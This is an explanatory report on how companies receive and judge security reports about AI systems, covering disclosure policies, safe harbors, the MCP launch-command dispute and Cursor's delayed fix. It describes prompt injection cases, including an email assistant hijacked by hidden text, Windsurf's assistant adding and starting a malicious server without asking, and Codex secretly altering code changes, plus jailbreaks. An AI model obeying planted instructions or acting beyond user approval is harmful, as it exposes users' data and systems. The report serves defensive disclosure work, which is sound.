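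The study found no reporting channel at 96 vendors, or 36%. About 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the rest gave little more than a contact address. Only 18% of the vendors mentioned AI flaws. Companies that provide AI models did better. Only 8% had no channel, and about half mentioned AI.

Piao and colleagues also counted how often the policies accepted or excluded particular types of flaw. These are the main types, with the acceptance rates that follow from their counts:

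| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data, accounts or functions | 19 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (corrupting training data) | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Damage to the system's integrity | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| Inference attacks (deducing private data from a model's outputs) | 4 | 1 | 80% |
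| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause errors) | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements a model makes up) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These counts are small. The 71% for prompt injection is ten mentions out of 14, and more than four-fifths of the vendors sampled published nothing about AI flaws. Still, it makes sense that vendors readily accept a flaw described by the security rule it breaks, and often exclude one described by its technique or by the offensive text that results. A researcher with the email attack should therefore write "a stranger can make the assistant forward a customer's password-reset emails" and mention prompt injection further down.

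Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. They call 46 "proactive". Nine of these, including Google and Microsoft, encourage AI reports and explain what they accept, while 29, including Amazon and Apple, mostly just list AI products or flaws. The other eight send AI issues to a separate, unpaid channel. Another 115 vendors are "silent": they take reports but haven't updated their policies for AI. The remaining 103 are labeled "restrictive", which is misleading because only seven of them refuse AI reports. The other 96 are the companies with no channel, so most of this group may never have considered AI reports.

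Policies that mention AI are also better in other ways. Of these, 67% include a safe harbor, compared with 18% of policies that don't mention AI, and 65% commit to response times, compared with 31%. This is probably because companies that have put work into their policies cover all three topics. Adding a paragraph about AI would not by itself make a company reply faster.

The study covers what companies had written up to August 2025, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, was among the silent vendors but had fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. Piao and colleagues could not see private bounty programmes. Gartner's lists favour established products, so the results may not hold for small vendors.

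At least two of the named vendors have changed their programmes since. OpenAI had been one of the eight with an unpaid side channel, but on 25 March 2026 it launched a paid Safety Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026). The bounty accepts prompt injection that hijacks a user's agent if the attack works at least half the time. The email attack worked in three of ten attempts, so it would not qualify, although an attacker could make up for the low success rate by sending ten emails. The public programme still excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for particular dangers. In May 2026 Anthropic closed its unpaid programme to new reports and sent researchers to its bug bounty instead.

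### What a safe harbor can promise

Some security researchers worry about legal threats. In *Under Pressure*, Doe and Whittaker (2026) surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 journalists. Of the researchers, 52% had received a legal threat. Among all respondents, 44% said that fear of threats, including threats from criminals, had affected their work. Doe and Whittaker recruited respondents through their own websites and social media, and people who had been threatened may have been more likely to respond. The survey therefore can't show how common threats are, but it does show that some researchers change what they do because of them.

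A company can give up its own right to sue researchers who test its products. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, drafted a commitment to this effect, based on US law. The company agrees to treat research that follows its rules as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and not to sue under the copyright law against bypassing technical locks. It also waives any terms of service that would forbid the testing. If someone else sues the researcher, the company will make known that the researcher acted in good faith.

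The waiver matters because AI companies' terms often prohibit what a tester needs to do. When Longpre and colleagues compared seven developers, they found that existing safe harbors mostly covered traditional security problems, such as getting into someone's account, so a researcher might not have had permission to try a jailbreak.

A company cannot guarantee that researchers won't be prosecuted. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that this "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". A company's permission also doesn't make it legal to generate images that are a crime to produce.

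It can't bind other companies either. The maker of the email assistant may rent its model from one company and connect to mailboxes run by another, and either could object to the test. GitHub, which hosts software code, deals with part of this problem by limiting what it tells affected third parties. It identifies a researcher only with her written consent, and shares even anonymous details only after the third party has promised not to take legal action against her. A small AI company should also ask its model supplier what testing it allows before inviting strangers to send hostile prompts through the company's account.

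A safe harbor protects researchers much less if the company alone decides who qualifies. In 2024 both Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues thought removing this condition was the most important part of a legal safe harbor. Under HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance, protection applies by default, the company can't judge good faith alone, and it can't withdraw protection afterwards. When the two sides disagree, HackerOne refers them to best practices and standards. Researchers still have some reason to worry, because no neutral party settles the dispute.

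In January 2026 HackerOne added a separate safe harbor for AI research, which covers tests of a model's behaviour, such as attempts to get past its safety measures. Research on conventional security flaws stays under the older safe harbor, and a company can adopt either without the other. New programmes on HackerOne get the older one automatically but have to choose the AI one. A company that adopts the AI version promises not to take legal action, grants limited exemptions from its terms, and supports researchers if others make claims against them. It covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. Adopting it adds a badge to the company's profile but doesn't change the programme's scope. A company could therefore display the badge while excluding its main AI product, so a buyer should read the scope as well.

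### Account bans and blocked requests

A company can hurt a researcher by closing her account, even if it takes no legal action. This does more harm in AI than in much ordinary software research, because she usually can't run a closed model anywhere else and may need the same account for all her other work. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, and Midjourney suspended the most. An artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted work lost access repeatedly, with no warning or explanation. Most of the evidence comes from the experience of the people proposing the reform, who kept the details private to protect colleagues. It shows that companies have suspended researchers, but not how often.

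Longpre and colleagues therefore also propose a technical safe harbor, under which companies would try not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. This is harder to provide than a legal safe harbor. A court can examine a researcher's conduct months later, but an exemption from blocking has to work during the test, when a criminal could exploit it by claiming to be a researcher. They suggest that universities or non-profits could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse of the access they grant. Alternatively, companies could offer a transparent appeals process and restore accounts they closed wrongly. Appeals seem more practical for a small company, which needs only one person with the authority to lift a ban.

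Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) report in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that OpenAI extended its safe harbor to some model safety research after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal, and that Anthropic later began paying for certain jailbreaks. But they found that none of the seven developers offered full protection, and they want governments to require safe harbors if companies won't adopt them.

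Disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for researchers, examined ten AI bills in seven US states, including four that had become law, in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). It found that the bills regulate large AI developers and create no new offences for researchers, but that none includes a safe harbor for authorised security research that uses an AI model.

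Disclose.io is mainly concerned about researchers who use AI as a tool. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has another reason to refuse any request that resembles hacking, even when the user has permission to test the system. The bills cover disasters, typically with more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, which is far more harm than any authorised test would cause. But a developer's filters have to block the ability to attack, however much harm would result. Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization", which excludes authorised tests, though a developer may still block them. Disclose.io calls this chilling effect an inference, and AI labs already refused such requests before the bills were drafted, so it is unknown how much difference the bills make.

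### One form for several companies

If the weakness in the email assistant comes partly from its rented model, other products built on that model may have it too. The researcher then has to find and fill in a form for each company. In 2025, Longpre and others called for standardised reporting and for ways to relay reports along the supply chain. For *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues studied 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations.

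They found that researchers often didn't know a channel existed or which flaws it accepted. Reporting forms varied widely, from seven fields on one of OpenAI's to 53 on one from MITRE, a US research organisation. Companies showed little sign of sharing reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Few reporting systems gave guidance on child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to possess even as evidence of a flaw.

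FLARE-AI is a shared form for reporting AI flaws. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the reporter gets directions to the proper authorities and the ordinary report ends there. The other two answers determine which further questions appear. Only six of up to 30 fields are compulsory. The reporter can download the finished report or send it to any of dozens of developers, coordinators and databases, in a format that their software can read. By default, the system keeps no copy.

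Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to changes. Nobody has yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes. Sending a report to a dozen organisations also adds risk, because any one of them could leak it. But a small company can use the research without adopting the form. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the exact model and version, and whether the reporter used it through a website, a programming interface or another product. People who handle reports also want to know whether the reporter has already published the flaw, but of the forms studied, only CERT's and Google's included this question.

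### The case for a narrow scope

Piao and colleagues recommend broader policies, but a company can have good reasons to keep its own narrow. It needs someone who can assess each type of flaw it accepts reports about, and a company with two security engineers may not have anyone who can judge a claim about biased output. A neglected report about bias helps no one, and it can delay the response to a report about stolen mail.

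Duplicate reports are a bigger problem for AI models than for most software. Researchers can reword one jailbreak in hundreds of ways, and each version looks like a new discovery to the person who found it. The company might pay repeatedly for the same underlying weakness.

A company might also have nothing it can directly fix. OpenAI argued that model safety issues don't suit a bug bounty because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Google excluded jailbreaks partly because each affects only the user's own session and complete prevention may be infeasible. A bounty pays people to find things a company can repair, so it works badly when the company can't, whether or not the behaviour counts as a flaw.

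These are good reasons not to pay for every report, but much weaker reasons not to read them all. According to Piao and colleagues, discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of publicly reported AI incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. Press coverage probably inflates the 41% figure. Even so, a company that turns these reports away loses an easy way to notice that a problem is getting worse. It can pay for reports of a short list of flaws, or for none, and still log the rest without promising to fix each one, as long as somebody reads the log.

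### A model policy for a small AI company

A ten-person company that sells the email assistant and has no money for bounties could publish something like the following, once a lawyer has checked the safe harbor. The deadlines are a judgement call, and the company should pick ones it can meet even in a bad week.

> **Contact.** Write to our security mailbox, listed in our security.txt file. An engineer reads it every working day. You may stay anonymous. **Scope.** Tell us about any way to get at another customer's data, or to make the assistant send, change, delete or reveal something its user did not ask for. The attack does not have to work every time. Send the steps, the version you tested, the number of attempts and how many succeeded, and say whether you have published anything. You can also report jailbreaks and harmful or false answers here. We log them all but may not be able to fix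 them. Never send us child sexual abuse material; report it to the authorities. **Testing.** Use only mailboxes and accounts that you control. Do not disrupt the service. If you find someone else's data, stop, tell us and delete your copy. **Replies.** We will answer within three working days, tell you within ten whether we accept the report, and update you every two weeks until we close it. If we reject it, we will explain why. **Payment.** We do not pay for reports. We will credit you by name if you wish. **Safe harbor.** We authorise research that follows these rules. We will not sue you or report you to the police for it, and we waive any of our terms that forbid it. If we disagree about your good faith, we will ask an outside expert whom we both accept. If we block your account by mistake, write to this mailbox and we will restore it. We cannot make these promises for prosecutors, our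 model supplier or any other company. We will not give them your name without your written consent, unless the law requires it. **Publication.** You may publish when we release a fix or 90 days after your report, whichever comes first. We may ask for more time, but the decision is yours.

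## Deciding whether a reported behaviour is a flaw or works as intended

A company with a good reporting policy still has to decide whether each reported behaviour is a flaw. AI vendors often reply that the behaviour is "expected". This can be correct, because software that works as documented may still alarm an outsider. But the reply can also end the discussion before anyone at the company has worked out who could get hurt.

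### Why AI makes the decision harder

An ordinary mail program only displays a message, but an AI email assistant may follow instructions in it. The assistant's language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one run of text, and can't reliably separate the parts it should follow from the rest. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), an industry list of threats from the Coalition for Secure AI, has a separate entry for failures to distinguish input from instructions. When a sentence hidden in an email hijacks the assistant, an engineer can truthfully reply that it read some text and followed the instructions in it, as the company built it to do.

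Outputs also vary, so if an attack works three times in ten, the company can call each success an ordinary model error. Whether that is fair depends on the rule the attack broke. A single success disproves the rule "The assistant never writes to a new address without asking." But every model makes some mistakes, so for a rule like "Summaries are accurate," a researcher would have to show that an attacker can cause a particular mistake much more often than it happens by chance.

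Engineers are tempted to describe weaknesses that have no patch as properties of the technology. HashiCorp at least tells customers in advance that it excludes some of them. Its Vault product stores companies' passwords and keys, and its *Security model for Vault MCP server* covers software that connects AI assistants to Vault. The threat model in that document leaves out the "inherent vulnerabilities" of the underlying AI models. This is reasonable, because HashiCorp can't retrain those models. But customers still have to plan for a hijacked model leaking their keys, which would harm them as much as a leak the threat model covers.

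### Three decisions in one reply

When a vendor calls a behaviour expected, it may mean that the report doesn't earn a bounty, that the behaviour isn't a vulnerability, or that the product shouldn't change. Payment depends on the programme's budget and published scope. A behaviour is a vulnerability if it lets someone get round a security rule. Whether to change the product depends on how much harm the change would prevent and what it would cost.

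A company can accept that a behaviour is a flaw without paying for the report or planning to fix it soon. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI assistants to other software, pay no bounties for vulnerabilities in the sample servers they publish as teaching examples, but they still ask people to report them. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author offers a competing product, Google responded to a report about Gemini CLI, its AI assistant for programmers, by calling the behaviour a known issue and planned no fix in the near term.

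A product can need changing even when nobody has found a vulnerability, for example because half its customers misread a setting and leave their mail open to colleagues. When a company rejects a report, it is useful to say separately whether it pays for that type of report, whether it agrees that the behaviour is a vulnerability, and what it will change. It could write, "We don't pay for this type of report. We agree that it is a vulnerability. We will add a warning, but we can't remove the weakness."

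### A procedure for deciding

An engineer can settle most of these reports by working through five questions:

1. Which trust boundary does the attack cross? Write down what the attacker could do before the attack and what they can do afterwards. If the two lists match, the attack has crossed no boundary.
2. Did the user see this particular action and choose it? Someone who switches on a feature has not agreed to everything a stranger can make it do.
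3. What does precedent suggest? Find out whether this company or another has fixed a similar behaviour or published a CVE for it.
4. Who can reduce the risk most cheaply? Compare the cost of one change by the vendor with the cost of the same precaution repeated by every customer, and allow for the customers who will get it wrong.
5. If the company changes nothing, what must customers know? They need to hear what an attacker can do, which set-ups are exposed, what precaution to take, and that no fix is coming.

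Suppose a researcher shows that hidden text in an email can make an AI assistant's summary say that a supplier has changed its bank account. The head of product replies that the assistant summarises whatever is in the message, and that the company never promised perfect accuracy.

A false summary caused by hidden text in an email is a vulnerability, whether or not the company's bounty covers it. Hiding the text gives an attacker an advantage over a stranger who lies openly in an email, because a customer who chose to read the summary sees the lie only there and can't judge the original. The company has already treated hidden instructions as a vulnerability when they made the assistant send mail. It can reduce the risk by stripping out invisible text and showing the original sentence beside any bank details, which takes much less effort than having every customer reread every message. It can't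 remove the risk, because attackers will find other ways to plant false details, so it should also tell customers to check those details with the supplier before paying.

A vendor that invokes shared responsibility is claiming that its customers can reduce the risk more easily than it can. The claim is fair if that's true and customers know they're expected to do so. It's unfair if the vendor first mentions this duty when replying to a researcher.

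### How MCP starts a program

In November 2024, Anthropic introduced MCP, a standard that lets an AI assistant use programs called servers, which provide tools for tasks such as searching a mailbox. A server can run elsewhere on the internet or on the same computer as the assistant. In the local arrangement, called stdio, the assistant's software starts the server and exchanges text with it directly. The developer supplies a command and its arguments, and MCP's software development kit (SDK), a set of ready-made code, runs the command with those arguments.

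*The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, by OX Security, a company that sells software security tools, contrasts proper and improper use of the MCP SDK. Normally, the SDK runs the command "python" with the developer's own program as the argument. If a careless developer instead passes along whatever a user types, an attacker can enter a command that deletes every file on the machine. The SDK returns an error if the program turns out not to be an MCP server, but only after running the command, so the files are already gone.

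People on the MCP project knew this mechanism was dangerous. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) requires applications that install local servers with one click to show the user the exact, untruncated command with a warning, and to wait for explicit approval. Cantina, another security company, reports that notes from a maintainers' meeting on 31 March 2026 contain the line "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution".

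MCP's launch mechanism isn't a vulnerability just because it is dangerous, since any tool that starts programs can start a harmful one. According to Cantina, an attack needs three things: a place where software accepts a launch command, a way for untrusted input to reach it, and an application that runs the resulting command with privileges useful to an attacker. MCP supplies the launch mechanism, and the developer who builds on it decides whether outsiders can reach it.

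### What OX Security found

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026 and published its research in April. It had found many products in which outsiders could choose the command. These are some of them, with the status that OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* gave at publication:

| Product | How an outsider could choose the command | Status |
|---|---|---|
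| LiteLLM | Log in and enter it as a new server's settings | Patched |
| Bisheng | Register an account, which anyone could do, and enter it | Patched |
| DocsGPT | Alter a network request to select stdio, which the settings page did not offer | Patched |
| Upsonic | Hide it in the arguments of a permitted command | Warning added |
| GPT Researcher | Get the victim to open a hostile web page | Reported |
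| Windsurf | Plant instructions in a web page that the AI assistant reads | Reported |

Windsurf is a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. In the attack, the assistant followed the planted instructions, added a malicious server to its own settings file and started it, without asking the user.

The research led to at least ten CVEs. The Hacker News (2026) also listed five earlier CVEs for the same basic problem, which other researchers had independently reported in products such as LibreChat and Cursor. OX ran commands on six live commercial platforms. It also submitted a harmless test version of a malicious server to 11 online directories of MCP servers, and nine accepted it.

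The six platforms are stronger evidence than the headline numbers, because they show that real companies had let untrusted input reach the launch command. The figure of 150 million downloads appears to combine 73 million for Anthropic's Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, another toolkit. The number of downloads is not the number of users, and one installation can include more than one of these packages. OX counted 7,374 exposed public servers, while the figure of 200,000 is an estimate.

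### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic declined to change the design. In the reply that flyingpenguin quotes, it called the behaviour "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and added that the design "does represent a secure default". OX's research made this reply public. When VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* appeared, Anthropic had made no public statement of its own and had not answered the reporter's questions. OX says Anthropic did not object to publication.

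After OX's first report, Anthropic updated its security file to say that stdio adapters "should be used with caution". This helps developers who read the file, but the code gives no warning to those who don't.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* says that the application and the local server may run with the same privileges, so the SDK does not protect one from the other. A malicious server can already run any code "by virtue of being run". The maintainers add that the stdio connection is not a sandbox, so it does not limit what a program can reach. This reasoning is sensible when the user chose to run both programs, but OX's main complaint was about an outsider who gets to choose which program runs.

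Other vendors also rejected OX Security's findings, and its *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* groups their reasons. Some said they had designed the system to let users run code. Others said their code only carries messages, so developers who use it must secure their own products. A few pointed out that users' code ran inside a sandbox. OX accepted that a sandbox protects other users' data, but replied that an attacker could still use the vendor's computers to mine cryptocurrency or disguise the source of other attacks.

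### The argument for leaving MCP alone

The best independent defence of the maintainers is Smimite's *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*. Smimite used OX's findings to audit a server that Smimite's own company publishes, and argues that the bug is in applications that let untrusted input choose the launch command. The SDK relies on the application to check that input, and an application that never accepts commands from outsiders does not have the bug. On this view, OX found a serious and common mistake in products built around MCP, but exaggerated by placing it at MCP's core.

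In the comments on Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*, a reader who builds AI agents argued that filtering the launch command achieves little if the attacker also controls the program it starts, because the attacker can put the malicious code there. This seems right about the directories of MCP servers, since someone who installs a malicious server runs the attacker's program however carefully the SDK inspects the command.

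*The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published by bdtechtalks, reports that the maintainers also want MCP to remain a flexible, universal standard that does not restrict what developers can run. A code editor that lets people add any server they like needs to accept commands that nobody at Anthropic has foreseen.

### The argument for changing it

OX's case rests on how many developers made the same mistake. Every product built on the SDKs inherited one design decision, so each developer had to notice the danger and guard against it separately, and many did not. The Hacker News quotes OX as saying, "Shifting responsibility to implementers does not transfer the risk." A change to the SDKs would reach all of these products as developers updated them.

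flyingpenguin considers Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, the most important case. Its developers knew about the risk and allowed only a few commands, including "npx", which downloads and runs packages of code. OX got past this in one step, because npx has an option that runs any command placed after it. So a developer who accepted the responsibility still failed to carry it out.

But Flowise is also evidence against part of what OX proposed. OX wanted Anthropic to block risky commands by default, and a list of permitted commands inside the SDK could have the same hole. The company's other proposals were:

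- to let users choose only from complete commands that the developer wrote in advance
- to make developers set a flag, named something like "allow unsafe command execution", before using a command that can vary
- to have directories accept only servers with a security declaration signed by a verified developer

Complete commands written in advance would close the hole that OX used against Flowise, but they would not suit a code editor that has to accept any server. The SDK can't distinguish a command written by the developer from one written by a stranger, so it would have to require the flag for every command outside an approved list. Many developers would probably set the flag without thinking, but a reviewer or an automated scanner could still find it in the code.

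### Applying the procedure

Outsiders clearly crossed a trust boundary in the products. A stranger who could only fill in a settings form or publish a web page before the attack could run commands on someone else's machine after it. Nobody crossed a trust boundary in the SDK alone, because the developer who calls it can already run any program on the computer where it runs.

Windsurf's user never approved the new server, whereas OX Security found that users of other AI coding tools had to click at least once, sometimes without knowing what the change contained. Cursor replied that this was by design because the user must accept the edit. That defence works only if the screen shows the full command, because otherwise the click shows only that the user trusted the assistant. The MCP project's rule for one-click installation requires the exact command to be shown, and it would make sense to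 apply the same standard when an AI assistant proposes the server.

Precedent also supports treating the products as vulnerable. Cantina describes an earlier Cursor advisory about a hidden instruction that made Cursor's assistant write a new server into the settings. Cursor stopped the assistant from changing the settings files without approval. None of the CVEs in OX's list is for the SDK itself, which supports Anthropic's view that the vulnerabilities are in the products. But the same mistake appears in more than a dozen products, which suggests that the SDK is easy to misuse.

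Anthropic can't easily prevent every such mistake, but it could make the safe method the easiest one. The SDKs could include a ready-made way to choose from approved servers, and print a warning when a developer accepts free-form commands instead. Changing the ten official SDKs would take some work, but less than adding separate precautions to hundreds of products. The warning would also alert developers to the danger while they were writing the code, whereas a note in a security file is easy to miss.

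Calling the behaviour "expected" was a fair response to the claim that the SDK has a vulnerability, but not a good reason to leave the SDK unchanged. Calling it a "secure default" is harder to defend, because the design is safe when the developer writes the command, but by default the SDK also accepts a command from anyone the developer allows to supply one.

### After the dispute

Anthropic had given MCP to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025, a month before OX wrote to the company, though Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic still maintained the main SDKs. A large revision of the standard was released on 28 July 2026. According to SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026), the internet company Akamai found that the revision strengthened login security and removed some older risks, but left developers with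 more to protect. Kale (2026) likewise argued in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that enforcement had moved from the protocol to developers and the companies that run it. The revision therefore continued the division of duties that OX had criticised.

Developers have continued to make mistakes. In October, *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on organisations that had each built the same weakness into their own MCP servers. In November, *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) described dozens more flaws that the security firm Alt Security had found with the help of an AI testing tool. One of them let the researchers bypass some login checks in Amazon's software and perform unauthorised operations in a test account. Amazon confirmed the flaw, told users to upgrade and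 thanked the researcher. Developers had released fixes for the five flaws that Alt Security made public, but many of those it reported privately were still open.

Alt Security's co-founder, Noa Hen, said that the flaws came mainly from how developers had used MCP, and did not blame any one company. She also praised Anthropic for handing the standard to a foundation. Her account supports Anthropic's position on where the bugs are, but also OX's argument that developers can't be relied on to avoid them. Her team needed only three days to find flaws once it used AI. However, the flaws Matthews describes differ from the launch problem, so they don't settle whether Anthropic should have changed the SDKs. The Model Context Protocol project's security group still lists the isolation of stdio programs among the topics it shares with another group.

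### Reports that assume the break-in

Researchers make the opposite error when they report normal behaviour as a flaw by assuming the attacker already has access that amounts to a break-in. In *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, the software maintainer defnull describes several such reports. The maintainer thinks AI tools produce many of them, especially when asked to find vulnerabilities in software that has no obvious ones.

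In one report, a web program stored signed data in users' browsers and could run harmful code if an attacker forged the signature. Forging it required first stealing the secret signing key. In another, a website could expose the computer's list of user accounts, but only if someone had already put a link to that list in the public folder. A third report showed that calling an internal function directly crashed it, but not that any outsider could reach the function.

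A similar report about the email assistant might warn that anyone with a customer's password can ask it for the customer's mail. The attacker could already read that mail by logging in, so the assistant gives them no new access. It would if five minutes with the password let the attacker plant an instruction that kept forwarding mail after the customer changed the password. defnull allows for such cases, and accepts that a bug deserves fixing if it makes another common bug much more harmful, though usually as an ordinary public bug without a CVE.

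The triage analyst should ask for a demonstration of the whole attack under realistic conditions, or for a plausible account of how each precondition could arise. If the attack needs an earlier break-in, the analyst should judge only the additional harm. Companies can prevent some arguments over whether a behaviour is a flaw by publishing a threat model that states their assumptions about attackers. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026), a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), discusses threat models as one way to handle large numbers of AI-assisted reports.

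One of defnull's examples resembles the complaint against MCP. A web framework let developers add information to its responses, and someone reported this as a vulnerability on the assumption that a developer would pass in untrusted text. defnull replies that code written for trusted input isn't flawed just because it fails to detect hostile input. Anthropic could say the same, but in its case developers really had been that careless, and OX had run commands on their live systems. defnull also expects documentation and defaults to be "clear and secure by default". By that standard, Anthropic should have put its warning where developers would see it, even if the SDK contained no vulnerability.

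A dispute about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is harder to judge. *When "Expected Behavior" Means RCE* (practiceoverflow, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's security testers hid an attack in a package of outside code that a project depended on. The package wrote a file of instructions for Codex, which then secretly altered every code change it worked on. OpenAI also classed this as expected. The attack requires a lot of access to begin with, since a malicious package running on a developer's machine can already do serious damage. But malicious packages are a familiar threat, and controlling the agent's later work may let the attacker do more. OpenAI's answer is sound only if the package could have done the same harm without Codex.

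### Jailbreaks and behavioural flaws

Some reports describe a user getting the model to behave badly, with no outside attacker or stolen access. Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has to decide when to warn a developer before publishing such results. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026, sorts them into two categories.

Transluce calls a reproducible weakness a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers could soon use it to cause concrete harm, and a specific, feasible fix exists. It usually tells the developer about these vulnerabilities first, and generally publishes within 60 days. Most other problems are behavioural flaws, such as flattery, manipulation or hate speech. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer about them in advance. It considers whether the developer is likely to fix the problem in time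 or whether it is an "unsolved scientific problem", and whether publicity would help consumers choose safer products.

This works well for deciding when to publish, because notifying a developer privately first helps little if they can't use the time to fix the problem. But it would be a bad definition for a vendor. A company could declare that its assistant has no vulnerability because nobody knows how to fix prompt injection, even though attackers could still steal its customers' email. Transluce doesn't apply the requirement strictly, since it counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities and many of them have no complete fix. These jailbreaks work on nearly any forbidden request, and Transluce includes them because they could help someone carry out a cyber or biological attack.

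Google's two reasons for excluding jailbreaks don't settle whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability. The first is that each jailbreak stays within the user's own session. That applies when a user tricks a model into swearing, but not when a user obtains instructions for a weapon, because the victims are outside the session. The second is that complete prevention may be infeasible, which doesn't affect whether a jailbreak gets round a security rule. If a developer tells customers or regulators that its model refuses dangerous requests, a reliable way to get past the refusals defeats a protection it promised. The developer should then reduce the weakness where it can and stop promising more protection than the model provides.

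## Handling a report from receipt to fix

After a company accepts that a report may describe a real flaw, someone there has to acknowledge it, reproduce the flaw, find an engineer to take responsibility for it, decide what to do, fix the flaw or limit the damage, publish a notice and credit the finder. Each step is fairly easy for a single report, but a report can stall unnoticed at any of them because the only person waiting for it is outside the company. One such report reached Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, in December 2025, and the company did not publicly confirm a fix until the following August.

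### A program called git.exe

Programmers keep a project's code in a folder called a repository and track changes to it with a program called Git. They often copy repositories from strangers. When someone opened a repository in Cursor on Windows, the editor ran Git to find the project's top folder. It looked for Git in several places, including the repository itself. If a stranger had put a malicious program called git.exe there, Cursor ran it without asking, giving it access to everything the user could access.

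The security company Mindgard found this flaw and demonstrated it with the Windows Calculator, renamed git.exe. A screenshot in Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* (2026) shows several Calculator windows, because Cursor ran the file repeatedly while the folder was open. The attack didn't involve the AI assistant.

Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told The Hacker News (2026) that Cursor had probably told Windows to run "git" without giving its location, in which case Windows also searches the current folder, though he had not verified this. A program can avoid the problem by giving Git's full location, a remedy that was already well known. The makers of Git Credential Manager Core, which handles logins for Git, fixed a very similar flaw in 2020, so technical difficulty doesn't explain what happened next.

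| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2025 | 0 | Mindgard emails Cursor's security address |
| 22 December | 7 | Cursor's promised five business days run out |
| 15 January 2026 | 31 | Cursor's chief information security officer (CISO) replies, and Mindgard resubmits the report through HackerOne |
| 16 January | 32 | Report closed as out of scope, then reopened once HackerOne reproduces the flaw |
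| 20 January | 36 | HackerOne confirms that Cursor has the report |
| 16 February to 1 April | 63–107 | Mindgard asks for an update four times and gets no answer from Cursor |
| 1 June | 168 | Mindgard tells HackerOne that it intends to publish |
| 14 July | 211 | Mindgard publishes the full details |

Cursor therefore had a reproduced report for 175 days before Mindgard published.

Most of these dates come from Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI systems and recommends it in the same post. The post is careless in places. It gives the number of Cursor versions released in the meantime as "197+" in one paragraph and "more than 70" in another, without explaining the difference. It also says the flaw was still present in the latest version tested, but Garraghan told The Hacker News that this was version 3.2.16, which Mindgard had last checked on 30 April. The central complaint is still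 sound, because Cursor later admitted that it had left Mindgard without an answer.

### Acknowledging and reproducing

A useful acknowledgement gives the researcher a case number, a contact and the date of the next update. Cursor promises on its security page to acknowledge reports within five business days. Mindgard waited 31 days for a substantive reply, and got it only after asking on LinkedIn whether anyone knew a contact at the company. Cursor's CISO said an automated system had failed to invite Mindgard to the company's private bounty programme on HackerOne.

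Automation sometimes fails, and the CISO at least acknowledged this failure and sent the invitation by hand. But Cursor apparently had no way to notice it without outside help. A company could catch such failures by sending itself a test report every week, or by having someone compare the mailbox with the list of open cases. This step has already failed if researchers are looking for a contact on social media.

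To reproduce a flaw, an analyst needs the exact version, the steps, and a machine that can safely run hostile code. The attack Mindgard reported was easy to reproduce because it consisted of one file in one folder. But Mindgard's report came back the next day marked "informative", a label for reports with no security impact. Many researchers would have given up then, but Mindgard objected, and HackerOne reproduced the flaw that same day. A rejection that cites the programme's rules but mentions no test suggests that nobody has tried the attack.

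### Finding an owner and making a decision

After 20 January the report needed an owner, one named person who could get engineers to work on it and had to account for its progress. HackerOne could pass messages along but couldn't change Cursor's code. On 1 April, HackerOne confirmed it had no update from Cursor either. Perhaps nobody at Cursor owned the report, or the owner had stopped replying.

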